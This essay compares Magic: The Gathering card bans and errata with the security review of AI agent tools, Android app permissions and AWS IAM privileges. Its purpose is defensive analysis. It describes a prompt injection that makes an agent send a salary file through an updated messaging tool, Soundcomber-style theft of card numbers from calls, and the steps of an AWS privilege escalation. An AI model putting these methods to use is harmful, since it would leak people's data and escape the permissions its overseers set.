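Oko, Thief of Crowns is a three-mana planeswalker that can turn a creature or artifact into an Elk with no abilities. It can do this every turn, which makes an opponent's more expensive cards hardly worth playing. Wizards banned Oko in Standard in November 2019, the month after its release.

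In *Play Design Lessons Learned*, Bryan Hawley, the team's leader, explained what had happened. Earlier versions of Oko got most of their power from a broader ability to steal cards, which was even less fun for opponents than the Elk ability. The team tried many designs while also rearranging the costs of other planeswalkers and working on a deck Oko was meant to support. Over "a slew of late redesigns", the team lost sight of how strong the card was.

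Oko was mainly too strong on its own, so it is evidence about the danger of late edits, not about combinations. Its nearest equivalent in an agent is a single excessive permission. It is also a less clear case of late editing than Nadu, since Hawley said there was no "clean and easy story to tell". Wizards had spent a year deliberately making Standard more powerful. It had also underestimated three-mana planeswalkers in general, partly by relying too much on opponents being able to attack them. The team might have misjudged Oko even with another month to test it.

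Hawley also argued that Play Design has to design cards as well as test them, because the purpose of a test is to decide what a card should be. The people who find a problem can then fix it themselves. But each redesign makes the card less like the one they tested, and people who have watched it change a dozen times may trust their old impressions too much.

### What a test covers

A playtest gives evidence about one version of a card among a particular set of other cards. If a designer then edits the card, that evidence still applies only where the edit makes no difference. Finding out where means checking the new text against the other cards, which is much of what the playtest was for.

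After the Skullclamp ban, Jon Kaus argued on Star City Games that Wizards should test every card in its final form. The exchange there included the point that programmers have known for decades to test again after a change. The site's editor answered that Wizards lacked the staff and time. The writer replying to Kaus added that most of these tests would prove nothing, since it rarely matters in a serious tournament whether a five-mana Beast takes 3 damage to kill or 4.

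That is a fair objection to repeating every test, but the edit to Skullclamp also changed only a few numbers, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs a test. A better guide is whether the new text lets a player cause something that the old text did not. The tougher Beast survives a little more often, while the printed Skullclamp lets its owner kill small creatures at will and benefit from it.

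Kaus also suggested a list of effects that should always get extra scrutiny, starting with drawing cards, producing mana and spells that cost nothing. According to the reply, Wizards already had such a list and now put effects that drew more than two cards only on sorceries, which are cards that players use once. That rule would not have covered Skullclamp, which draws two cards.

Wizards already had the knowledge it needed to catch the problem with Nadu. In the response that Cards Realm reprinted, Rosewater said that Wizards considers abilities with no cost broken and has stopped making them, although they remain in older formats. As with the Guardian, a short list of possible partners would have been enough. A search of the card database for old cards that target a creature at no cost would have quickly turned up Shuko.

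### Rosewater's defence of late changes

After the ban, many players told Wizards to stop making late changes. Rosewater replied that most such changes improve the game. Without them, he said, many more broken cards would reach players, and many others would be too weak to use. The public mainly notices the changes that fail. There will always be a last day for changes, and moving it earlier would only leave less time to design, test and revise.

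Rosewater is probably right that late changes do more good than harm, though he gave no figures, and outsiders cannot count the broken cards that Wizards fixed before release. His point about the last day is less convincing for Nadu, where the trouble was the gap between the last playtest and the last change. Wizards could narrow that gap without moving the deadline by keeping a few testers until the end. It could also limit changes after testing to text that people had already played with. For example, it could have removed Nadu's first ability and kept the tested version of the second. The card might then have been dull and unpopular, which is the drawback Rosewater had in mind, but that would have been a small problem compared with a season of Modern built around Nadu.

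Majors's account includes an example that supports both sides. Early in the set's development, a card called Amped Raptor produced a combo that made turns take far too long. The designers tried several changes that failed to remove the combo, and finally redesigned the card. They were plainly right to change it, but they needed further testing to discover that their first fixes had failed.

Rosewater also rejected the demand that Wizards playtest everything. He said that tens of millions of players do as much testing in their first minute with a set as Wizards can do before release. Ten million people playing for one minute would put in about 167,000 hours, more than eighty years of full-time work for one tester. This gap in testing time is a good reason not to expect Wizards to find the best Nadu deck. It matters less for Shuko, because players picked it out in preview season, largely by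 reading the card.

### An update to one tool

The same problem arises when somebody updates one of an agent's tools. Suppose a company's agent has 50 tools, including a file reader and a messaging tool. The messaging tool takes a message and a destination, which must be one of the company's own chat channels. A reviewer approves the two tools together because the agent can send a file's contents only to colleagues.

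Some months later, the supplier of the messaging tool allows messages to any web address so that customers can connect other chat programs. The tool keeps its name and purpose, and the file reader is unchanged. But a prompt injection could now make the agent send the salary file to a stranger's server. The reviewer's approval depended on the short list of destinations, just as the old Nadu's safety with Shuko depended on the words "an opponent controls".

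The approval of this pair therefore lapses, as does the approval of every other combination that includes the messaging tool. When a tool changes, all its combinations need to be reviewed again. With 50 tools, that means 49 pairs and 1,176 triples. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take one reviewer about a day and the triples about five weeks. Earlier judgements about the other 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples still stand because those combinations don't include the changed tool.

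Combinations that the reviewer rejected remain dangerous, because the tool can still do everything it did before. If an update only shortens the list of destinations, the approvals remain valid, and the reviewer may want to reconsider the rejections. A change to a list of destinations is easier to judge than a change to a card, because anyone can see whether one list contains another. The designers of Skullclamp mistakenly thought they were weakening the card when they lowered a number.

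A program can make that comparison whenever an update arrives and flag the update for review if the permitted inputs have grown. Nobody then has to decide whether the change is worth mentioning, as someone did with the Skullclamp memo. Until the review is finished, the developer can keep the old version if the supplier still offers it. The comparison would not catch an update that changes what the tool does with the same inputs, such as one that copies every chat message to an outside archive. A developer could instead treat each new version as unreviewed, but would then have to spend another five weeks reviewing triples, even if the update only corrected a spelling mistake.

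## What bans and errata show about forecasting card interactions

When Wizards of the Coast releases a card into Standard, it is in effect predicting that the card will be safe there. When it bans the card, it withdraws that prediction. The Guardian and Nadu bans are part of a public list that goes back to the 1990s. Anyone can use the list to work out how long the bad predictions lasted and, for some, what went wrong.

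### Standard bans since 1999

Wizards of the Coast banned 62 cards in Standard between 1999 and 2026. MTG Wiki's *Banned and restricted cards/Timeline* covers the 59 bans up to the end of 2025, and three more followed in August 2026. Wizards' *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026) for 30 November made no changes to Standard. The table below covers the 49 cards banned up to 2023. The number after each card is the number of days from its set's release to the announcement of the ban. Bans that applied only to single-game matches online are left out.

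| Ban announced | Cards and days since release | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1999 | Earthcraft 504, Lotus Petal 504, Dream Halls 364, Recurring Nightmare 259, Fluctuator 140, Time Spiral 140 | October 1997 to October 1998 |
| 11 March 1999 | Memory Jar 24 | February 1999 |
| 1 June 1999 | Mind Over Matter 351 | June 1998 |
| 1 June 2004 | Skullclamp 116 | February 2004 |
| 1 March 2005 | Disciple of the Vault and five artifact lands 516 each, Arcbound Ravager 389, Darksteel Citadel 389 | October 2003, February 2004 |
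| 20 June 2011 | Jace, the Mind Sculptor 500, Stoneforge Mystic 500 | February 2010 |
| 9 January 2017 | Reflector Mage 353, Emrakul, the Promised End 171, Smuggler's Copter 101 | January to September 2016 |
| 26 April 2017 | Felidar Guardian 96 | January 2017 |
| 13 June 2017 | Aetherworks Marvel 256 | September 2016 |
| 15 January 2018 | Attune with Aether 472, Rogue Refiner 360, Ramunap Ruins 185, Rampaging Ferocidon 108 | September 2016 to September 2017 |
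| 21 October 2019 | Field of the Dead 101 | July 2019 |
| 18 November 2019 | Veil of Summer 129, Oko 45, Once Upon a Time 45 | July and October 2019 |
| 1 June 2020 | Agent of Treachery 325, Fires of Invention 241 | July and October 2019 |
| 3 August 2020 | Growth Spiral 556, Wilderness Reclamation 556, Teferi, Time Raveler 458, Cauldron Familiar 304 | January to October 2019 |
| 28 September 2020 | Uro, Titan of Nature's Wrath 248 | January 2020 |
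| 12 October 2020 | Lucky Clover 374, Escape to the Wilds 374, Omnath, Locus of Creation 17 | October 2019, September 2020 |
| 25 January 2022 | Alrund's Epiphany 354, Faceless Haven 354, Divide by Zero 277 | February and April 2021 |
| 10 October 2022 | The Meathook Massacre 381 | September 2021 |
| 29 May 2023 | Fable of the Mirror-Breaker, Invoke Despair and Reckoner Bankbuster 465 each | February 2022 |

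Across all 62 cards, including the 13 banned in 2025 and 2026, the median delay is 362 days. Wizards acted within two months on only four: Omnath, Memory Jar, Oko and Once Upon a Time.

The delay is a poor measure of how long a danger stayed hidden. Players found the Guardian's loop before the card went on sale, but the ban came 96 days after release. Other cards were fairly safe until a later set added a card that combined dangerously with them, so for part of their delay there was little to find.

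The bans are also very unevenly spread, with 8 in 1999, 11 in the next seventeen years and 43 from 2017 onwards. Shortly before that last run began, MTGGoldfish's *The History of Standard Bannings* argued that Wizards had largely fixed the problem, and that about 90% of the old bans could no longer happen because the company had stopped printing such cards. It also warned that Wizards might still go wrong with cost-reducing effects and new types of card, and gave Emrakul and Smuggler's Copter as examples. Those warnings were good, since Wizards banned both cards in January 2017, but the article was badly wrong that the problem was largely fixed.

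### Memory Jar

Memory Jar gives each player seven new cards for a turn. At the end of the turn, players discard any of those cards they have left and take back their old hands. Another card, Megrim, deals 2 damage to an opponent for each card they discard, so one use of the Jar could deal 14 damage and a second could end the game.

On 1 March 1999 Wizards banned six cards to end a long run of combo decks. Wizards overlooked Memory Jar, which became legal in tournaments that same day, and had to ban it ten days later. Memory Jar gives each player seven new cards, as does Time Spiral, one of the six cards already banned. According to MTGGoldfish, a Memory Jar deck had appeared at a tournament before the ban, but according to Cards Realm, Wizards banned the card before anyone could play it in one.

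If Cards Realm is right, this was a successful but late forecast. Either way, Wizards had just dealt with one card that refilled players' hands and did not immediately apply the lesson to the next one. Testers made much the same mistake with Splinter Twin and the Guardian eighteen years later.

### The reasons for thirteen recent bans

Hipsters of the Coast's *Bans Beget More Bans* (2020) criticized ban announcements for leaving out the design thinking behind the cards and any lessons learned. The 2025 and 2026 announcements give more detail, enough to sort their 13 bans by cause. The *Banned and Restricted Announcement* of June 2025 explained seven bans (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2025), the November 2025 announcement covered three (Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues, 2025), and the August 2026 announcement covered another three (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026).

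In this coding, a ban counts as a combination if Wizards named another card and gave what the two do together as the main reason. It counts as partly a combination if this was one reason among several, and as one strong card if Wizards named no other card.

| Card | Released | Ban announced | Days | Cause | Partner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cori-Steel Cutter | 11 April 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 80 | One strong card | |
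| Heartfire Hero | 2 August 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 332 | Partly a combination | Manifold Mouse |
| This Town Ain't Big Enough | 19 April 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 437 | Partly a combination | Stormchaser's Talent |
| Abuelo's Awakening | 17 November 2023 | 30 June 2025 | 591 | Combination | Omniscience |
| Hopeless Nightmare | 8 September 2023 | 30 June 2025 | 661 | One strong card | |
| Monstrous Rage | 8 September 2023 | 30 June 2025 | 661 | One strong card | |
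| Up the Beanstalk | 8 September 2023 | 30 June 2025 | 661 | One strong card | |
| Vivi Ornitier | 13 June 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 150 | Combination | Agatha's Soul Cauldron |
| Screaming Nemesis | 27 September 2024 | 10 November 2025 | 409 | One strong card | |
| Proft's Eidetic Memory | 9 February 2024 | 10 November 2025 | 640 | Partly a combination | Winternight Stories, Quantum Riddler |
| Badgermole Cub | 21 November 2025 | 10 August 2026 | 262 | One strong card | |
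| Gran-Gran | 21 November 2025 | 10 August 2026 | 262 | One strong card | |
| Stormchaser's Talent | 2 August 2024 | 10 August 2026 | 738 | Partly a combination | Boomerang Basics |

That makes two combinations, four partial ones and seven strong cards. The median delay for these 13 is 437 days.

The rule probably undercounts combinations. Hopeless Nightmare makes an opponent discard a card when it comes into play. The effect is modest unless other cards repeatedly return Hopeless Nightmare to its owner's hand to be played again. Wizards blamed the decks that did this but didn't name a particular partner card. Gran-Gran was strong because of a family of cards called Lessons. If these two are counted, eight of the 13 bans depended on other cards to some degree.

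MTGGoldfish classes all eight cards banned in 1999 as combo pieces. It attributes the 2005 and 2011 bans to dominant decks and falling attendance. Felidar Guardian was clearly banned for a combination and Oko mainly for its own strength, but this report does not classify the other 28 bans between 2017 and 2023 by cause, so these figures do not show a trend.

Klomparens and colleagues at Wizards wrote that Standard was increasingly defined by groups of cards that work well together, more than by strong individual cards. One likely reason is that Wizards extended the time cards spend in Standard from two years to three in 2023. If that makes the card pool 50% larger, the number of possible pairs grows by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25.

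### What Wizards had expected

For a few of these cards, Wizards also described its original forecast. The forecasts failed in quite different ways.

It failed to find the Vivi Ornitier combination at all. Vivi is a three-mana creature that can, once a turn, produce as much mana as the damage it deals in combat, and it grows when its owner plays most kinds of card other than creatures. Agatha's Soul Cauldron can remove a dead creature from the discard pile and lend its abilities to any of the owner's creatures that have a +1/+1 counter, which makes a creature bigger. If the dead creature is Vivi, all of these creatures can produce mana as Vivi does. The Cauldron had been in Standard for 21 months when Vivi arrived.

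After players found the pair, Wizards of the Coast knowingly left it legal for a time. In its *Standard and Moving Ban Announcement*, the company wrote that Vivi was "warping the Standard format and likely needs to go". It refused an emergency ban but brought its next announcement forward from 24 to 10 November. Wargamer's *MTG deletes Vivi Ornitier from Standard, and it's about damn time* (2025) dates the notice to September, so at least 41 days passed between the notice and the ban.

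Wizards waited partly because players had already bought cards and booked travel for a season of qualifying tournaments. When it had tried banning cards at any time, a few years earlier, players had speculated about bans every weekend. Wizards also thought the problem might shrink, because red aggressive decks were beating the Vivi deck more than 60% of the time and it considered it entirely possible that they were the best decks in Standard. This second forecast also turned out badly. By November, the Vivi deck had taken at least five of the top eight places at each of three large tournaments, and Wizards conceded that competitive Standard had suffered. The company's internal term for a true emergency is a "Felidar" situation.

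Waiting for problems to appear before acting is easier to defend in Magic than with an AI agent that can leak salaries. At worst, a bad season stops players enjoying the game for a few months.

Wizards saw the danger of Abuelo's Awakening but misjudged it. The card takes an artifact or enchantment from the discard pile and puts it into play for as little as four mana. Omniscience, an enchantment that normally takes ten mana to play, lets its owner play the cards in their hand without spending mana. Klomparens and Klomparens said that four mana was less than the company normally requires for an effect like Abuelo's Awakening. The designers had hoped that opponents would cope because the returned card also becomes a creature, which is easier to destroy. Decks combining the two cards made up about 20% of the field at a Pro Tour in 2025.

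Proft's Eidetic Memory is the most instructive of the three, because the forecast was right when Wizards made it. The card rewards its owner for drawing extra cards. So few cards worked well with it in testing that the designers made another card in the same set to go with it. They expected the resulting deck to turn up occasionally and rarely be among the best. They were right for seven months, until a new set added Fear of Missing Out, which gave the deck a way to deal a lot of damage at once, and later sets added more. Klomparens and colleagues concluded that the designers should have asked how likely they were to make more cards that suited Proft's, and that the answer was "extremely", because Magic always has cards that let players draw more.

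This question is easier to answer than which future card will cause trouble. A developer approving an agent's file reader cannot know every tool users will add next year, but can be fairly sure that some will send messages.

### Errata and the return of Flash

Wizards can also change what a card does. *A Brief History of Magic's Rules* lists unanticipated exploits among the main influences on the rules, along with commercial pressure and the need to limit the game's complexity.

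Most errata only correct wording. In 2009, for instance, Wizards replaced "comes into play" with "enters the battlefield" on thousands of cards without changing how they worked. Other errata deliberately weaken cards. Cards Realm describes a 1999 erratum for cards that let their owner untap enough lands to recover the mana used to play them. Players were repeatedly bringing some creatures with this ability into play by other means and making unlimited mana, so Wizards changed the cards to untap lands only when played from the hand.

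Weakening a card through errata disables a combo in every format at once, which a ban does not. But people can then no longer learn what the card does by reading it. Wizards of the Coast came to dislike that and began restoring old cards' printed effects, which created a new forecasting problem.

Flash is a two-mana card from 1996. As printed, it lets a player put a creature from their hand into play and then either pay the creature's cost, less two mana, or lose it immediately. Wizards later changed the text so that the creature came into play only if the player paid, then restored the printed effect in 2007.

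By then there was a new card to consider. Protean Hulk, released in May 2006, is a seven-mana creature that does something useful when it dies: its owner may search their deck for creatures costing six mana or less in total and put them all into play. With the restored Flash, one version of the deck worked like this:

1. The player spends two mana on Flash, puts the Hulk into play and declines to pay for it.
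2. The Hulk dies, and the player fetches four copies of Disciple of the Vault, which cost one mana each.
3. The player also fetches five artifact creatures that count as costing nothing. They have no toughness, so they die as soon as they arrive.
4. Each Disciple takes 1 life from the opponent for each artifact that dies. Four Disciples and five artifacts take 20 life, which is usually the whole game.

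A Flash deck won a large Legacy tournament that May, and in June Wizards banned Flash in Legacy, a format that allows nearly all old cards. Flash had existed with its printed text for years before the Hulk came out, and during the Hulk's first year only the weakened Flash was available. Neither period was evidence that the restored text was safe. Flash needed a new review, as an updated tool does, and that review had to include the cards released while the old restriction was in force.

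### Time Vault

Time Vault, from Magic's first set in 1993, was meant to let a player save a turn for later. It starts tapped and does not untap normally. Its owner can skip a turn to untap it, then tap it later to take an extra turn. Any other effect that untaps it lets the owner take an extra turn without skipping one.

According to MTG Wiki, Wizards limited players to one copy of Time Vault in January 1994 and banned the card that March. Under a later wording, Time Vault needed a counter to grant an extra turn, and it received that counter only when its owner skipped a turn. Players could then no longer get free turns by using other cards to untap it. Wizards allowed the card in Vintage, the format with the largest card pool, from April 1996.

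The repair didn't cover a card that used the Vault for something else. Flame Fusillade, printed in 2005, lets each of a player's cards deal 1 damage by tapping. Under the Vault's wording at the time, a player could untap it at any moment by agreeing to skip a future turn, as many times as they liked. A player could therefore agree to skip 20 turns, deal 20 damage, and end the game before skipping any of them. Wizards then changed the Vault's text so that a player could skip a turn to untap it only as that turn was about to begin.

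In 2008 Wizards removed the counter from Time Vault to bring the card closer to its printed text. Voltaic Key, an old artifact that untaps another artifact for one mana, could now untap the Vault each turn, so a player with both could take every remaining turn of the game. That September Wizards banned the Vault in Legacy and again limited Vintage players to one copy. Wizards had lifted its Vintage limit on Voltaic Key the year before, when the Vault's counter still made the pair harmless.

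Each rewording dealt with the combination people knew about. The designers would have needed to write a general rule, such as "nobody gets an extra turn without first giving one up", and check every card's text against it. Even that check would have missed the combination with Flame Fusillade, which wins without an extra turn.

### Choosing which card to ban

Banning one card was enough to break up the combination of Flash and the Hulk, as it was for the Guardian and Saheeli. The independent committee that then ran the Commander format banned Protean Hulk in 2008, allowed it again in 2017, and banned Flash in 2020.

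Wizards made a similar swap in Pioneer on 30 November 2026, when it unbanned Amalia Benavides Aguirre and banned Wildgrowth Walker. It had banned Amalia in August 2024. Amalia explores, which often makes it bigger, whenever its owner gains life. The Walker gives its owner life whenever one of their creatures explores, so each card can keep setting off the other. With the Walker banned, players still can't combine the two cards in that format.

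The choice of which card to ban matters more when a new partner can replace the banned card. Stormchaser's Talent is a one-mana card that its owner can upgrade for four mana to get back a used spell. This Town Ain't Big Enough returns up to two cards from play to their owners' hands. A player could return the Talent along with an opponent's card, replay and upgrade the Talent to recover This Town, and repeat this every few turns. In June 2025 Wizards banned This Town, partly because of this loop, and left the Talent legal.

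Less than five months later, Wizards released Boomerang Basics, another card that takes little mana to cast and can return the Talent to its owner's hand. In August 2026 Wizards banned the Talent too, partly because it worked so well with Boomerang Basics late in the game. Production takes six months, so Wizards had probably finished Boomerang Basics before it banned This Town. It could still have checked the sets in production for other cards that return things from play, and asked whether banning This Town would be enough.

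### Companions, and the one that everybody foresaw

In April 2020 the set *Ikoria* introduced ten creatures called companions. A companion started outside the deck, and its owner could play it from there once a game if the deck met a condition. Lurrus, for example, required that every creature and other permanent in the deck take two mana or less to play. Magic players normally have to draw a card before they can use it, so a combo deck can fail because the right card never comes. A companion was always available, so a suitable deck could rely on combining it with any of its other cards.

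In May Wizards banned Lurrus in Legacy and Vintage. According to MTG Wiki, this was the first Vintage ban for a card's strength since 1996. Vintage usually limits players to one copy of a card that is too strong, but that wouldn't have helped because a companion needs only one copy.

On 1 June Wizards changed the rule for all ten cards, requiring players to spend three mana to put a companion into their hand before casting it. The change came 46 days after the companions arrived in Standard, according to MTG Wiki. *Magic's New Normal* (Hipsters of the Coast, 2020) described it as the first time Wizards had weakened a whole mechanic after release. Because the ten cards shared a rule, one change could weaken them all in every format, while bans would have required a separate decision about each card in each format.

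The three extra mana evidently mattered more in some formats than in others. Wizards unbanned Lurrus in Vintage in February 2021, but banned it in Modern and Pioneer in 2022 and later banned two other companions in Modern.

The Commander committee had banned another companion, Lutri, without needing tournament results. Lutri requires a deck to contain no more than one copy of any card apart from lands, which every Commander deck already has to do. Any deck that could include Lutri's two colours would have gained an extra card without giving anything up, so the committee announced the ban as soon as Wizards previewed Lutri.

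This forecast was easy because it required comparing only two rules, one of which guaranteed that the other was always met. Nobody had to work out how a game would go. The same kind of comparison would show that a messaging tool restricted to company channels can no longer be treated as internal once its supplier allows messages to any address. The effects of Lurrus in Vintage were harder to foresee because they depended on how strong a deck players could build from cards with low mana values.

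### Cards that can change after release

On *Magic: The Gathering Arena*, another digital version of the game, Wizards runs the Alchemy format, where it can alter cards. It suspended Cori-Steel Cutter there on the day it banned the card in Standard, and brought back a weaker version in August 2025. Leyline of Resonance went through the same process in about a month. A suspension removes the danger immediately, which gives the designers time to rewrite the card.

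A rebalanced card can still combine dangerously with another card. Epicflix reports that in May 2026 Wizards banned Sewer-veillance Cam in Alchemy because it produced too much mana with a rebalanced version of Vivi Ornitier. Quick changes make such mistakes easier to correct, but they also produce more versions to check.

### What the ban list leaves out

A list of bans doesn't show what share of dangerous combinations Wizards of the Coast's testers missed, because it leaves out the ones they caught. If they missed two in a year, that would be half of the total if they had caught two others, but 1% if they had caught 198, and the public would see the same two bans in both cases.

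Other denominators are easier to find but measure different things. The 13 cards banned in 2025 and 2026 came from 13 consecutive Standard releases with about 3,600 cards between them, including basic lands, so Wizards banned roughly one card in 280. The cards in those releases form about 6.6 million pairs. Having only a couple of bad pairs among them is weak evidence of good testing, because nearly all the pairs are harmless and a tester who approved every one without looking would score almost as well.

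Wizards occasionally mentions a combination it caught, such as the one that led it to redesign Amped Raptor during work on *Modern Horizons 3*. Even that example is not a clear success, because Wizards banned the redesigned card in Modern six months after release. These few anecdotes don't show how many combinations the testers found.

Bans made in advance are also hard to score because they keep anyone from seeing whether the cards would have been harmless. Wizards banned 17 *Modern Horizons 3* cards from Historic, an Arena format, before anyone could play them there. Wizards sometimes reverses such a ban, as when it allowed Counterspell in Historic in 2025 after banning it in advance in 2021, but by then the other cards in the format had changed.

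The number of missed combinations is uncertain too, since Wizards leaves many combos alone and bans cards for reasons that have little to do with missed interactions. In 2005 it banned eight cards from one deck because people had stopped enjoying Standard and were staying at home, though Aaron Forsythe conceded that the tournament data were not especially bad. In 2011, Jace was in 88% of the decks that reached the second day of some large tournaments, and Wizards was prepared to see whether players would tolerate a single dominant deck. MTGGoldfish argues that falling attendance forced a ban. In November 2025, Wizards said that it might act against a Modern deck called Amulet Titan if the deck's long turns kept delaying tournaments.

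Some bans are forecasts. In August 2026, Klomparens and Klomparens explained that Wizards was banning Gran-Gran and Stormchaser's Talent partly to stop their decks from dominating once Badgermole Cub was gone. Wizards also banned the Cub without waiting for the new season's tournaments to confirm online data showing that the leading Cub deck won over 57% of its matches. It did wait to ban The Fantasticar, which players had identified as dangerous during previews, because it is reluctant to ban cards in advance in the oldest formats. It banned the card in Legacy 45 days after release.

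Like bans and errata, published incidents involving AI agents don't show what share of dangerous combinations reviewers miss, because developers seldom announce the ones they catch before launch. Developers could count those catches by recording every combination that reviewers reject. They could also plant known dangerous combinations among the permissions under review and see how many the reviewers find. That would give a miss rate, though only for the kinds of danger that someone had thought to plant.

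## Android and cloud permissions, earlier lists of forbidden combinations

Businesses had a rule against dangerous combinations of permissions long before AI agents existed. Under separation of duties, one person may not both create a payment and approve it. An employee with only one of these permissions needs a colleague to complete a payment, but an employee with both can invent a supplier and pay it.

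In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson illustrated the rule by dividing a purchase into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, a false payment will not match the other records. Some organisations never give one person two conflicting rights. Others let people hold both but stop them from approving payments they created themselves, which suits a small office but requires a system that records who did what. Both versions fail if two employees conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who handles each transaction, so that conspirators could not count on handling the same one.

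Researchers later wrote similar lists for Android phones and for Amazon's cloud, where there are many more permissions and they change much faster.

### Kirin's nine rules

An Android app has to declare the permissions it wants in a file called a manifest. In 2009, users saw these permissions when they installed an app and had to accept all of them or do without the app. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues pointed out in *Drebin* (2014) that many users simply accept. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel proposed a more careful check in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009). Their program, Kirin, compared each app's manifest with a list of rules during installation and could refuse any app that broke one.

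They derived the rules from an analysis of what could go wrong on a phone. For phone calls, it went roughly like this:

1. They identified something worth protecting, in this case the user's conversations.
2. They worked out how Android handles it. When a call starts, Android notifies any app that has permission to read the phone's call state.
3. They asked how an attacker could misuse this. An app could wait for that notice, record the call and upload the recording.
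4. They wrote a requirement that would prevent the misuse: an app must not be able to record calls and send them elsewhere.
5. They translated the requirement into things Kirin could read in a manifest, since it had no other information about the app.

The resulting rule forbids an app from having all three permissions to read the call state, record audio and use the internet. An app without the first permission isn't notified of calls, one without the second can't record, and one without the third can't itself upload the recording.

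The three permissions are not quite a minimal unsafe set, because an app with only microphone and internet access can send out what people say near the phone. Requiring the call-state permission as well keeps the rule from flagging every voice-messaging app. That seems reasonable, but the rule then misses some apps that could eavesdrop.

Kirin had nine rules. Two of the others barred apps from combining access to the user's location (precise in one rule, approximate in the other) with internet access and permission to start when the phone does, since such an app could track its user all day. Another barred apps from both receiving and altering text messages, since such an app could hide incoming ones. One rule covered a single excessive permission, meant for debugging other apps, rather than a combination.

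Enck and his colleagues tried the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's Android Market. Ten apps broke at least one rule, so a reviewer had to look closely at only about 3% of the sample. Five of the ten had dangerous functions that warranted extreme caution, while the other five seemed to need their permissions for their stated purpose. The test gives little indication of how many malicious apps the rules would miss, because the sample consisted of popular apps rather than known malware.

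Arp and colleagues later compared Kirin with Drebin, a program that learns suspicious patterns from examples, using 123,453 ordinary apps and 5,560 samples of malware. Drebin caught 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the ordinary apps, and it outperformed Kirin. Arp and colleagues rightly objected that hand-made patterns are often unavailable for new malware, but Drebin needed thousands of malicious apps to learn from, which somebody had to write and release first. Enck and colleagues wrote Kirin's rules about a year after the first Android phone went on sale, by reasoning about what an app could do. Their approach is the more useful precedent for finding a danger before it is exploited, even though the rules caught less malware.

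### Apps that pool their permissions

Kirin checks one app at a time, so it can approve two apps that together have a forbidden set of permissions. *Android Security Permissions* (Orthacker, Teufl and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates this with two apps. The first had permission to read the phone's location, which seemed reasonable because it could pass as an app that shows users where they are. It also quietly offered the location to other apps. The second, which looked like a simple Twitter reader, had permission to use the internet. It fetched the location from the first app and posted it on Twitter. A user who carefully read both apps' permissions would have seen nothing alarming in either list.

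*Soundcomber* (Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) had already demonstrated such an attack with an app that may use the microphone but not the internet. The paper names Kirin as the kind of check the app was meant to pass. The app records the start of a phone call, recognises a credit card company's automated line from the greeting, and picks out the card number as the user speaks or types it. Because it identifies the company by sound, it doesn't need the permission that shows which number the user dialled. Another of Kirin's rules forbids combining that permission with the microphone and the internet.

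Soundcomber then has only sixteen digits to send. It can pass them to a second malicious app by changing the phone's vibration or volume settings, which the other app reads. It can also have the phone's ordinary web browser open an address that contains the digits, which doesn't require a second malicious app.

Schlegel and colleagues built a defence that blanks all recording while the user is calling a number on a protected list, such as a card company's. This protects the card number from any combination of apps that gets it through the microphone, without anyone having to know which apps might cooperate. However, somebody has to compile the list of phone numbers.

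Finding cooperating apps is harder. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, searched more than 50,000 apps, which make about 1.25 billion pairs. They considered it impractical to examine every pair and triple in detail, so they recorded which protected resources each app could use and how it could send data to other apps or receive it from them. They then used rules to pick out groups of apps that could exchange data and together carry out a known kind of attack.

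Through this search, the researchers found what they believed was the first case of app collusion outside a laboratory. The apps all contained a software library called MoPlus and communicated with each other to coordinate when its potentially harmful code ran. *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration* (2018) reports that the library was in more than 5,000 Android packages. The case differs somewhat from Soundcomber because every app already contained the potentially harmful code.

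Cooperation between apps is usually innocent. The same article describes how a user can share a product from Amazon's shopping app through the Facebook app, a feature listed in the shopping app's description. Blasco and colleagues' rules cannot distinguish such sharing from theft, since the apps may do the same things in both cases. An analyst has to compare the apps' behaviour with their descriptions and judge what the developers intended. The rules also detect only the kinds of collusion that someone has already described. A program that looked for unusual behaviour might find others, but Blasco and colleagues noted that nobody could confirm this until new attacks appeared.

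A rule against a combination of permissions therefore has to cover all the components that can pass data to each other, not just what a user installs as one item. The tools of a single agent always pool their permissions. If two agents exchange messages, a reviewer should check their combined permissions.

### From a few ordinary rights to full control

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. A company that uses it gives each employee and program certain permissions and usually reserves full control for a few administrators. In privilege escalation, someone uses the permissions they have to obtain more.

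Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* described 21 ways to do this. Rhino tests companies' security by attacking their systems with permission, and it built on earlier research by another security company, CyberArk. One of its methods involves a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and a function, which here means a small program that Amazon runs on request. The attacker needs three rights: to assign a role to a function, to create functions and to run them. The method works as follows:

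1. The attacker writes a few lines of code that make their own account an administrator.
2. They create a function containing this code and assign it an existing role that is allowed to change people's permissions.
3. They run the function. Amazon carries out the code with the role's permissions, and the attacker now controls the company's whole account.

A programmer who builds and tests functions might reasonably have the rights to give a role to a function, to create functions and to run them. If the programmer had only the first right, there would be no function to give the role to. A programmer with only the other two could create and run functions, but could not give a new one a role's powers.

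Removing the right to run functions blocks this combination but not a similar one. Rhino's next method sets the function to start whenever somebody adds an entry to a database table. The attacker then adds an entry or waits for someone else to. Removing the right to assign powerful roles blocks both methods, just as banning Nadu broke all its pairs.

The danger also depends on facts missing from a list of the attacker's permissions. If the company has no powerful role that a function can use, the three rights gain the attacker little or nothing. According to Rhino, the method's effect can range from no escalation to full control.

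As Rhino described them, 14 of its 21 methods need only one permission. For example, a user who can rewrite the policy that sets their own permissions can grant themselves every permission. A permission like that is excessive by itself, so only the other seven methods involve permissions that are dangerous in combination.

### How the catalogues grew

Rhino's list was specific enough for others to test. Bishop Fox's *Escalator to the Cloud* describes how one of the security company's testers tried each of the 21 methods and sorted them into five broad groups. Rhino Security Labs added three methods in a second article. *Elevating Access* (Agavriloae, 2024) put the number of methods Rhino had documented at 28.

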